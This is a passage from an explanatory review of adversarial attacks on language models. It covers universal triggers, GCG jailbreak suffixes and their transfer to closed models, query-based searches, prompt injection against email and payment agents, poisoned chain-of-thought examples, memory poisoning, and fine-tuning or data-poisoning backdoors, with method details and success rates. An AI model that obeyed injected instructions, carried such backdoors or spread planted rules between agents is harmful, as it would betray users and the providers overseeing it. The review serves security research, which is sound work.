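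They deliberately searched on a simple model, BiDAF, and tested the triggers on three other models without using those models' gradients. One of the three, QANet, has a different architecture, and the other two are versions of BiDAF that represent words differently. They also repeated the search with the gradients of two BiDAF models that differed only in their random seeds. The table includes their test of the false answer without any surrounding words.

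| Text placed before the paragraph | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "january 2014" alone | 28.6% | 19.2% | 26.5% | 7.7% |
| Trigger found on one model | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Trigger found on two models | 39.4% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 18.4% |
| "new york" alone | 16.9% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Trigger found on one model | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
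| Trigger found on two models | 42.9% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

Much of the triggers' apparent transfer on "when" questions comes from the false answer itself, although Wallace and colleagues say that the triggers "readily transfer". QANet chose "january 2014" 19.2% of the time with no trigger words around it and 20.8% of the time with them. The evidence for transfer is better on "where" questions, because the models rarely chose "new york" without trigger words. Searching on two models helped in some cases, most clearly with ELMo on "where" questions, and slightly hurt in others.

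Some trigger tokens helped only against the model that Wallace and colleagues had used to find them. They deleted tokens, querying the ELMo version to see which deletions helped, and raised its failure rate to 42.8% on "when" questions and 51.3% on "where" questions. This required only the model's answers, so an attacker can use a few queries to improve a trigger found on another model.

They also ran the search on GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. Making a fluent model continue any text with one exact sentence is hard, so they looked for triggers that produce a type of content instead. A six-token trigger found on the 117-million-parameter version made it write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and made the 345-million-parameter version do so in 58 of 100.

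### Why some triggers work

Wallace and colleagues traced many of the SNLI triggers to the training data. Earlier researchers had found that certain words in the second sentence are associated with certain labels, whatever the first sentence says. A standard measure of such associations is pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log\frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here p(w, c) is the probability that an example contains the word w and has the label c. Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions and some word appears in 300 pairs. If the word had nothing to do with the label, about 100 of those pairs would be contradictions and its PMI would be 0. If 270 are contradictions, its PMI is log 2.7, or about 1.

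"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, and most of the other triggers scored near the top for the labels they produced. A model that has learned to rely on such words will make errors when an attacker adds one. But some triggers, such as "adoptive" and "conspicuous", ranked in the bottom third, so a word's association with a label doesn't fully explain why triggers work.

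The researchers then tried words with a high PMI instead of running the search. Adding "no" cut Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, and adding "tv" cut it to 1.45%. An attacker can find these words just by counting words in a public dataset, without gradients or queries to any model, so access to the data can replace access to the weights when the training data is this lopsided.

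The data may also explain why the models' predictions on contradictions were harder to change. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't share words with every possible first sentence, so it can't exploit that tendency.

Word counts were much less useful on SQuAD. The researchers counted which words tend to appear near the answers to each type of question and built twenty triggers from the highest-scoring ones. On BiDAF, the best trigger succeeded on 29.1% of "when" questions and 19.9% of "where" questions, barely better than the false answer alone. The gradient search reached 44.0% and 46.7%, so here it found something that word counts did not.

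The attack seems to have exploited the way question-answering models match a question to a type of answer. When Wallace and colleagues shortened every question to the single word "when" or "where", the triggers succeeded against BiDAF every time. The researchers could also replace "new york" with "los angeles" in a finished trigger without reducing its success. The surrounding words apparently make BiDAF treat a phrase as the answer to a "where" question, and almost any place name works.

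### From harmful triggers to useful prompts

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the search to find added words that make a pre-trained model give the correct label, in order to find out what the model had learned before any fine-tuning. For example, the input is a film review, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and the words the model predicts for the blank determine the label.

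The algorithm is nearly the same as in 2019, except that it maximises the probability of the correct label. RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of the review sentences correctly with an automatically found prompt, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten one. A fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled 96.7% correctly. The best prompt contained the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", so text that looks like gibberish to a reader can have a consistent and even helpful effect on a model.

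### Triggers found before fine-tuning

An attacker may not have the weights of a company's fine-tuned classifier, but can often download the pre-trained model it was built on. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether triggers found on the pre-trained model still work after someone else has fine-tuned it.

They compared two ways of fine-tuning. The conventional method adds a new classification layer on top of the model. The prompt-based method keeps the fill-in-the-blank format of pre-training. For example, a developer might put "It was [blank]" next to each review and train the model to fill the blank with "good" or "bad".

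Xu and colleagues hid words in Wikipedia text and searched for triggers that made RoBERTa-large worst at guessing them. The search requires no labelled data and no knowledge of the eventual task. They then tried the triggers on classifiers for six tasks, including fake news, hate speech and film reviews. The table gives averages over the six tasks for five-token triggers. An attack on a text counted as a success if any of three triggers worked.

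| Classifier attacked | Random words | Triggers found on pre-trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, prompt-based fine-tuning | 18% | 50% |
| BERT, prompt-based fine-tuning | Not reported | 41% |
| RoBERTa, conventional fine-tuning | 7% | 9% |

The triggers transferred to the prompt-based classifiers, even those built on BERT, but were hardly better than random words against the conventional ones. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that conventional fine-tuning drastically changes the vector the classifier takes as input, so a trigger designed around the old vector loses its effect, while prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the model's behavior closer to what it was before.

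Conventional classifiers may still be vulnerable. The search for triggers against them used a different objective, and a better one might succeed. Someone who obtains the fine-tuned weights can also run the search directly on them, as Wallace and colleagues did with their classifiers.

The results behind the 50% figure varied widely with the wording around the blank. On news topics, for example, the average was 44% with a standard deviation of 38 points. The developers in these experiments also had only 16 examples per label for most tasks, and the triggers became less effective with more data.

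For comparison, Xu and colleagues used a version of Zhang and colleagues' method to plant backdoors in the same pre-trained model. The backdoors succeeded 99.5% of the time on the prompt-based classifiers, and extra training data made little difference. An attacker who can alter the pre-trained weights gets a much more dependable trigger than one who can only read them.

Many of the triggers found in the unaltered model resembled the labels on website buttons and video players. Xu and colleagues attribute this to pre-training data collected from the web without removing such fragments. The model apparently learned false associations with them, which the search exploited.

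### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known successor to these searches is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to attack chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call the trigger a suffix because it comes after the user's request. The loss is the negative log probability of a chosen output text. To find a suffix that works for many requests, Zou, Wang and colleagues sum the gradients over those requests, much as Wallace and colleagues averaged them over reviews.

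The main difference between AutoPrompt and GCG is that AutoPrompt picks one position in the trigger and checks candidate swaps only there, while GCG shortlists candidates at every position, checks a random sample from all the shortlists, and makes the best swap. With 20 positions and 512 checks, GCG averages about 26 checks per position. If the most useful swap is equally likely to be at any of the 20 positions, AutoPrompt will choose the wrong position 19 times out of 20.

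GCG and AutoPrompt use the same number of forward passes per step, but on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, GCG produced the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases and AutoPrompt in 25. Zou and colleagues call the difference between the methods "seemingly minor" and were surprised by the size of its effect. Since AutoPrompt uses gradients too, the comparison suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on how well the search uses them. Some of the suffixes also worked on other models, although Meade and colleagues later found such transfer inconsistent.

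GCG suffixes are usually as unreadable as the triggers of 2019, which makes them easier to filter out. Readable triggers are possible, at least for classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports successful triggers that look natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim for sentiment analysis.

### How suffixes affect attention

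Word counts at least partly explained the SNLI triggers. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) looked inside chat models, mostly Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, to explain how jailbreak suffixes work. They measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output of the attention heads at the last position before the reply begins.

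GCG suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other text added in the same place. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the output, and the user's request contributed almost nothing. The suffixes that worked on the most requests tended to dominate most strongly. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the final positions of the prompt, nearly all the previously successful attacks failed. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that the suffix's influence on those positions causes the attacks to succeed.

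## Do adversarial triggers work on models whose weights the attacker cannot see?

An attacker can't run GCG on a closed model, because outsiders can't compute its gradients. They can instead search for a trigger on an open-weight model and hope it also works on the closed one, or query the closed model many times and use its answers to guide the search.

### Triggers found on other models

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that suffixes optimised on open-weight chat models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families also made closed models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comply with harmful requests. Many readers concluded that one trigger would work on almost any model. If that were true, keeping weights secret would offer little protection.

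In 2024, Meade and colleagues tested on 13 open-weight models whether adversarial suffixes optimised on some models also work on others. They used three sets of source models that had produced transferable suffixes in 2023: the smaller Vicuna alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna and of Guanaco. For each set, they optimised three suffixes on 25 harmful requests, allowing up to 24 hours per suffix, and then tried the suffixes on the other models.

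Their measure subtracts what a model does without the trigger:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\big(0,\; \text{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}}\big)$$

ASR here is the share of requests that get a harmful answer, which can be well above zero even without a trigger. Koala-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to 32% of one set of unaltered requests. Meade and colleagues had a separate model judge the answers, whereas Zou and colleagues had checked them for particular strings, a less reliable test.

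Suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Those from two of the three source sets worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat, and those found on Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco-7B. The mean increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β.

Those three models had all gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models whose developers had used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, were much more susceptible. The two groups also differ in other ways, so Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Llama2-7B using three supervised methods. One of the resulting models learned to imitate Llama2-7B-Chat's answers. It had evidently learned to refuse, since without a trigger it gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests, averaged over five test sets, but it was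 still far easier to attack than Llama2-7B-Chat.

#### Weak triggers or strong models?

Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find triggers that transfer to preference-optimised models, not that no such triggers exist. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw little transfer to GPT-4, but they draw few conclusions from closed models because the provider may have added filters or patched the model.

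The zeros also reflect how poorly GCG did on these models even with full access to their weights. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only four points, so they can't be expected to work on other models.

A better search method can raise the success rate. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, changed the loss to focus on the parts of the target reply that the model still found unlikely. Their attack succeeded on 99.5% of requests to Llama2-7B-Chat, compared with 66.0% for GCG. They optimised a separate suffix for each request, which is easier than finding one that works for 25 requests, so neither figure is comparable with Meade and colleagues' results. But the gap between the two figures suggests that some of the model's apparent robustness was due to the search method.

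Even with the weights, an attacker can fail. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG, run directly on each model with a separate suffix for each request, succeeded 77% of the time on Mistral and 5% on Llama-3-8B. The paper attributes the difference to Meta's preference training.

### Measurements from 2026

Older closed models remain easier targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised a suffix on Vicuna-7B that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and the Flash versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.

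*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested several newer models by attacking AI agents that handle email, payments, travel bookings and workplace messages in a simulation. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and surrounds it with 30 optimised tokens. An attack counts as a success only if the agent carries out the instruction.

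Researchers ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, then tried the resulting triggers on seven other models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model attacked | Tokens optimised for one task | Tokens optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
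| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% each | Below 2% each |

Transfer outside the Qwen family was poor even though Hofer and colleagues used only attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B. Transfer within the family may also be weaker than it looks, because the figures in the table don't subtract the success rate of the hidden instruction alone. Without optimised tokens, that instruction succeeded on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in the messaging tasks and 20% in the banking tasks, though almost never in the other two groups.

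The closed models in this test date from 2025 and have since had successors, so the figures don't settle how current models would do.

### Why some triggers transfer

#### Similar representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose that a jailbreak transfers to another model when it is strong on the source model and the two models represent text similarly. They tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

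To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal vector for every prompt. They then listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model. If G and G′ are the two models' sets of neighbour links, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If the models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, for example, m is 60/140, or about 0.43.

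When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one always predicted fairly well whether it would succeed on the other. Prompts also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

This correlation could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues increased the similarity deliberately. They trained a source model to imitate a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one case this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks, including suffixes that GCG found on the trained source model, then transferred better to the target.

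An attacker can do this with text queries alone, and the queries need not look suspicious. This may also help explain why suffixes from Vicuna work on GPT-3.5, since Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. However, Angell and colleagues tested only open-weight targets, and most of the 33 types of jailbreak in their main test were techniques such as role-play, which need no token search.

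#### Text and internal vectors

An attack on a model's internal vectors should transfer less well than an attack through text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a simple model. Suppose one network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of input x and w is a vector of output weights. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every x, and any text that fools one fools the other.

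Now suppose that the attacker adds a vector δ to the internal representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but the second's becomes

$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\varphi(x)+\delta\big) = w\cdot\varphi(x) + w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

The attack has the same effect on both networks only if w · (Qδ) equals w · δ. If Q is a random rotation and the representation has 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first network changes the second network's output by only about 1.2% as much on average, and is as likely to push it in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

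Gupta and colleagues tested whether soft prompts, which are sequences of optimised vectors given to a model in place of token embeddings, transfer from one language model to another. The prompts almost never transferred between independently developed models, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in their fine-tuning. The internal vectors of those versions pointed in nearly the same directions, with cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

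An attacker who can only send text can't use a soft prompt. The result still matters for fine-tuned models, because it suggests that fine-tuning often leaves the internal geometry of the pre-trained model largely intact. If a developer fine-tunes a public model, attackers may therefore be able to develop triggers on the public version, which is a close copy. But whether a trigger survives depends on how the developer fine-tunes, as Xu and colleagues found with their classifiers.

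The proof shows that text attacks can transfer, but not how often. It assumes that two networks agree on every input, including gibberish, whereas real models may agree on ordinary text but differ on strange suffixes. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. A single suffix's success rate could range from 0% to 100%, depending on the target model. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model.

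#### The refusal direction

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties of the suffix itself. They started from a model's refusal direction v, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier research had found that subtracting this direction makes models refuse less. If a is the activation at the end of the prompt, a suffix's push is

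$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}}\cdot v \;-\; a_{\text{request + suffix}}\cdot v$$

A large push means that the suffix makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one to the model.

One study generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four small chat models and tested them on requests that weren't used to find them. On Qwen2.5-3B, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 when the other measured properties were at their averages. For suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the same increase multiplied the odds by nearly 4.

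When Ball and colleagues changed GCG to favour a larger push, its success rate across requests on Llama 3.2 rose only from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. The push is therefore more useful for predicting an attack's success than for increasing it, at least when used this way.

Suffixes also transferred much better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Similarity can't explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two. A suffix strong enough to overcome its refusals may be more than strong enough for Qwen, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding that a suffix's strength on the source model affects transfer.

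### Searching with queries alone

The other substitute for the target's gradients is to measure the loss from the model's outputs. If the film-review classifier reports its probabilities, the attacker can add a candidate word to a negative review and read the probability of "positive". If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the loss for that label falls from 4.6 to 2.3, so the attacker keeps the word and tries another change. The attacker learns which of the tested words is best, but gets no estimate for the thousands of untested ones.

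*TrojLLM* (2023) applied this idea to classifiers that developers build by prompting a language model. Its attacker is an ordinary customer who has a few example texts and no access to the weights or gradients. The attacker searches for a universal trigger and a prompt that makes it effective. Texts without the trigger still get correct labels under this prompt, so others may download and use it. The attack depends partly on distributing the prompt, since the victim has to adopt it.

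#### The cost of measuring the loss

For a chat model, the attacker usually wants a particular reply y of n tokens. The loss for trigger t is a sum over those tokens:

$$L(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid x,\, t,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big)$$

Some services once returned the probability of every token in the target reply in a single query. According to *PAL* (2024), only one of Google's models still offered this in early 2024. On other services, an attacker needs at least one query per token of the reply, and about twice as many if the service reports only the few most likely tokens.

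A 500-step GCG run scores 256,000 candidates. If the reply is 20 tokens long and each token takes one query to score, the run needs 5.1 million queries for one harmful request. At a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a minute, the search would take three and a half days, and optimising over 25 requests would take about three months. A rate limit therefore gives the provider time to notice the search, though it doesn't make the search impossible.

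Attackers don't need to compute the full loss for every candidate. The loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so the running total never falls. The attack in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) therefore abandons a candidate as soon as its partial loss exceeds the loss of the worst candidate worth keeping.

OpenAI made such attacks more expensive, according to the same work. Around September 2023, it stopped reporting probabilities for tokens in the customer's own prompt, but attackers could still reconstruct the loss from other features of the service. In March 2024, OpenAI blocked the main shortcut for this reconstruction. As of May 2024, attackers could still infer the probabilities through repeated queries, at a much higher cost. A fine-tuning service can reveal similar information if it reports to customers how well the model predicts their training examples.

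#### When the model returns only text

If the film-review classifier returns only a label, the attacker cannot see that a trigger has raised the probability of "positive" from 0.01 to 0.10. The attacker can count how many reviews in a batch change label, but this count often stays at zero until the trigger is fairly good.

Attackers can combine transfer with queries to the target model. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) assumes that the probabilities of closed models are unobtainable, so it computes its loss on open-weight models. It then tries every candidate from the search on the target, which succeeds significantly more often than trying only the one with the lowest loss. The best candidate on the open-weight models may not be the best on the target, and trying the others takes only a few extra queries.

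An attacker can also get a graded score from the target's text responses. Hofer and colleagues adapted a method called TAP, in which one language model writes candidate attacks and another rates the target's responses from 1 to 10, giving credit for partial progress. The first model uses these ratings to revise its attacks. On Qwen3-4B, attacks written to work across many tasks succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG, which used the model's weights. TAP was also faster, taking 2.4 hours per run compared with 21.9 for GCG. The ratings were crude, since only about half the attacks that the rating model judged successful had actually succeeded.

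The same method succeeded in 4.7% of attempts against GPT-5. Over four separate searches, at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the combinations of user task and malicious instruction, and this second figure matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. None of the attacks on GPT-5 worked on travel tasks, which Hofer and colleagues had left out of the search, so the attacks were far from universal.

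TAP's attacks are readable sentences, many of which claim some authority over the agent. They resemble social engineering more than the token sequences of 2019, and their quality depends on the model that writes them. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5 to write the attacks, success across tasks on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%.

### Are gradients necessary?

TAP and GCG differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate what the gradient contributes. Hofer and colleagues therefore also ran GCG with random tokens in place of its gradient-based shortlist, keeping everything else the same. On the messaging and office tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the ordinary version about 25%. They suggest that the loss is so irregular in this setting that the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of swapping a token. *Jailbreaking LLMs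 Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) also searches by making random changes and checking a model's output scores, and Hofer and colleagues cite it as matching gradient-based methods.

The random version of GCG still needed the model's probabilities to choose among its candidates, so this result is evidence that the attack doesn't need gradients, but not that it can work without access to the model. The result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, and it doesn't contradict the usefulness of gradients against the classifiers and question-answering models of 2019.

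An attacker does not need gradients from the target model to search for a trigger. In principle, they could try every possible trigger and look only at the labels the model returns, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, so in practice the search needs guidance. Gradients provide it with little computation, and fairly reliably for classifiers, but the attacker can instead use probabilities, ratings of the replies or a similar open-weight model. Withholding the weights still makes the attacker's work slower and less certain, and most attempts failed on the closed models that Hofer and colleagues tested.

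## How does planting a backdoor differ from prompting a closed model?

Someone who prompts a closed model changes only its input. The weights stay the same, so the next customer gets the same model. Planting a backdoor changes the weights, so it can affect later users who type nothing unusual and have no contact with the attacker.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply y, given its context c and its weights θ:

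$$p(y \mid c;\, \theta)$$

The context c is all the text a model reads to produce one reply, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. A prompt changes c in one conversation, whereas a backdoor changes the model's weights θ, which every conversation with that model shares.

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day. A successful jailbreak affects the conversation in which the attacker types it. If the model had a backdoor whose trigger came up by chance in one conversation in 10,000, the payload could appear in 100 conversations a day with no further work by the attacker.

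That figure assumes an ordinary trigger. Few people will type "cf", so an attacker who picks a rare string like that has to find a way to get it into the context. Typing it into their own chat gives them a model that misbehaves only for them, much as a jailbreak would. The backdoor harms other people when the trigger arrives by another route, such as a company's name in a review or a date in a log, or when the model makes decisions on someone else's behalf, as a spam filter does.

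### The attacker's position

The table compares six positions. "By chance" means that somebody uses the trigger without knowing what it does.

| Attacker | What they control | When | Does the effect outlast the conversation? | Who else is affected | Who supplies the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who writes prompts | Their own messages | During use | No, unless the application saves it | Usually nobody | The attacker, if the attack needs one |
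| Author of a document the model reads | A web page, email or file | Before or during use | No, unless the application saves it | People whose assistants read the document | The document contains it |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The examples used to train one version | During fine-tuning | Yes | Anyone who uses that version | The attacker, or a user by chance |
| Supplier of training data | Some of the examples | Before training | Yes | Everyone who uses the trained model | The attacker, or a user by chance |
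| Publisher of weights | Every weight in the published copy | Before download | Yes, though later fine-tuning may remove it | Anyone who runs the copy or a model built on it | The attacker, a user by chance, or the user's own fine-tuning |
| Insider with write access to stored weights | The weights that the organisation runs | Before or between deployments | Yes, until someone restores the original weights | All users of that model | The attacker, or a user by chance |

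Researchers disagree about whether an attack made only of text can be a backdoor. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia et al., 2025) makes "no fine-tuning" one of its three classes of backdoor attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) excludes text-only attacks because they change no weights. It lists four kinds of access: supplying data, editing weights, uploading data to a fine-tuning service, and publishing an adapter. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that people add to a model they already have, so its publisher can spread a backdoor without distributing a whole model.

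The choice of definition matters in practice because a defender who inspects the weights or the training data won't find a hidden rule that is only in a prompt.

### Poisoned demonstrations in a prompt

In chain-of-thought prompting, people often put a few solved examples, including the reasoning steps, before a question to show a model how to answer. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang et al., 2024) used such examples to imitate a backdoor without any training.

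An honest example consists of a question q, reasoning steps s and an answer a. The attacker alters some of the examples in the prompt as follows:

$$[\,q,\; s_1,\dots,s_M,\; a\,] \;\longrightarrow\; [\,q \oplus \tau,\; s_1,\dots,s_M,\; s^{*},\; a^{*}\,]$$

The altered question contains the trigger τ, and s* is an extra reasoning step, which multiplied the result by 2.1 in the arithmetic tests. If the correct answer is 20, the altered example gives 42 instead. The other examples are unaltered, so the extra step appears only with the trigger. When the attacker adds τ to the victim's question, the model follows this pattern and applies the extra step.

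The attack succeeded 76.6% of the time on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on Google's PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4, averaged over six sets of reasoning problems. When the altered examples had a wrong answer but lacked the extra step leading to it, the success rate never exceeded 18.3%. All four models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

These rates measure whether the model followed the malicious step, even if it then miscalculated. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 2 followed the step 82% of the time but reached the attacker's intended answer only 5% of the time. Without an attack, it could solve only about a third of those problems. Any wrong answer may be enough for an attacker who wants to cause errors, but one who wants a particular number needs a model that can do the calculation correctly.

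Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to the attack. GPT-4 fits that claim, but PaLM 2 was slightly more susceptible than GPT-3.5 even though its average accuracy without an attack was lower (62% against 73% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting). Four models are weak evidence for a trend. Taking a majority vote over ten answers didn't protect the models, as the attack did at least as well with voting as without it in 41 of 48 comparisons.

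Prompting also imitates a backdoor imperfectly in other ways. GPT-4's accuracy on questions without the trigger hardly changed, but GPT-3.5's fell from 59.6% to as low as 42.6% on the same mathematics problems, a drop that a user might notice. The trigger's position also mattered on some tasks. On a set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-4 followed the malicious step 97% of the time when the trigger came at the end of the question, but only 6% when it came in the middle. On three other tasks, moving the trigger made little difference.

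The attacker needs to edit the victim's prompt, but needs no access to weights or training data. Xiang and colleagues suggest this could happen through a malicious prompt-writing service or a compromised tool that intercepts prompts. Someone with that much control could often just change the question or openly tell the model to give wrong answers. Poisoned examples in the prompt are more useful to an attacker who writes a template that other people reuse, and who can't control the questions they put into it.

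A company that builds such a template into its product exposes all of its users, much as a backdoored model would. But the rule exists only in the context, so the software has to supply it again for every conversation. The model answers normally once the company deletes the altered examples, and other customers of that closed model never encounter the rule.

### Rules stored outside the weights

An application can also save text and give it back to the model later. Many AI agents keep a memory of past work, search documents, or read an instruction file whenever they start. A malicious instruction that gets into any of these sources can outlast the conversation even though the model's weights never change.

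*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) collects several laboratory demonstrations of this. In AgentPoison, researchers added malicious records to the memories or document collections of three kinds of agent. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned and almost no effect on ordinary performance. In AgentWorm, a single message led agents to write malicious instructions into their startup files, carry them out after a restart and pass them to other agents. All three steps succeeded in 63% of trials, and the instructions survived five restarts in every test of persistence.

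The attacker in these cases may only have written a document or message, but the effect can resemble a backdoor, because one text can plant a rule that a later, harmless-looking text can activate. The two kinds of attack need different repairs. Clearing the memory removes the planted rule but not a backdoor in the weights, and a poisoned memory remains even if the model is replaced.

An attacker can also divide the rule between the weights and the surrounding software. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with access to both the model's later training and the program that prepares its input. The program counts how many different trigger words a user has typed and adds a hidden token to the input according to the count. The attacker trains the model to respond to these tokens in stages. The model reasons correctly at first, then leaves out a necessary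 step, then includes a false step but still gives the right answer, and finally gives a wrong answer.

The model's weights and the mechanism that inserts the hidden tokens do little without each other. Someone who copied only the weights would have a model that responds to the tokens, but nothing to insert them. The attack therefore requires more access than most others in this field, but the attacker needs none after deployment.

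### Fine-tuning a closed model

A backdoor planted through a fine-tuning service, like those that Souly and colleagues put in GPT-3.5-turbo, normally exists only in the customer's own version of the model. If the customer is the only user, it harms nobody else directly. The risk to others arises when one party trains the model and another relies on it. Suppose a company hires a contractor to fine-tune a closed model to label film reviews. The contractor poisons the training examples, and the company, seeing good accuracy on ordinary reviews, puts the model on its website. Anyone who knows the trigger can then get the model to label a negative review as positive, and the contractor no longer needs access to the company's account to do so.

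This arrangement is plausible because, as Zhao and colleagues note, some users outsource all training to third parties when their computing resources are limited. A firm that only supplies examples could do the same damage, but it would have less control because it doesn't choose the training settings or the rest of the data. The company could examine the weights of an open-weight model, but with a closed model it can examine only the model's answers and, if the contractor hands it over, the training file.

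Providers check fine-tuning jobs, mainly for harmful content. In 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described two automatic checks that the company runs when customers fine-tune OpenAI models on Azure. Before training, Microsoft scans the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and refuses to deploy it if too many replies contain such content.

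OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, as of June 2026, lists 13 categories in which the company tests each fine-tuned model, including propaganda, illicit acts and sensitive data. OpenAI blocks a model that fails too often in any category, and advises customers to run their own evaluations. Content checks like these can miss a payload that looks harmless, such as a wrong label on a film review, or one that appears only with a trigger the testers don't know.

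OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so any backdoor planted before the deadline could remain in use after it.

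### Reaching everyone through public text

To backdoor a closed model for all its users, an outsider would have to poison the provider's own training data. They could do this by placing poisoned documents on public web pages that the provider collects for training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 such documents were enough to backdoor a model. This attacker needs no account with the provider and may never query the model before its release.

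The attacker also has very little control. They have to publish the text before the developer collects it, without knowing whether it will pass the developer's filters or how later training will affect the backdoor. Once the model is released, they can test the backdoor by typing the trigger, but if it fails, they will learn little about why.

As Matsuoka points out, those experiments only taught fairly small models to produce gibberish, so they don't show that 250 documents could teach a leading commercial model to steal data.

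### Attacks outside the laboratory

The experiments above show what an attacker could do, but they don't show that such attacks have happened. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a dormant rule had spread through many AI agents and then caused the coordinated destruction that the paper analyses. This doesn't rule out other backdoor attacks, such as a single quiet theft. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

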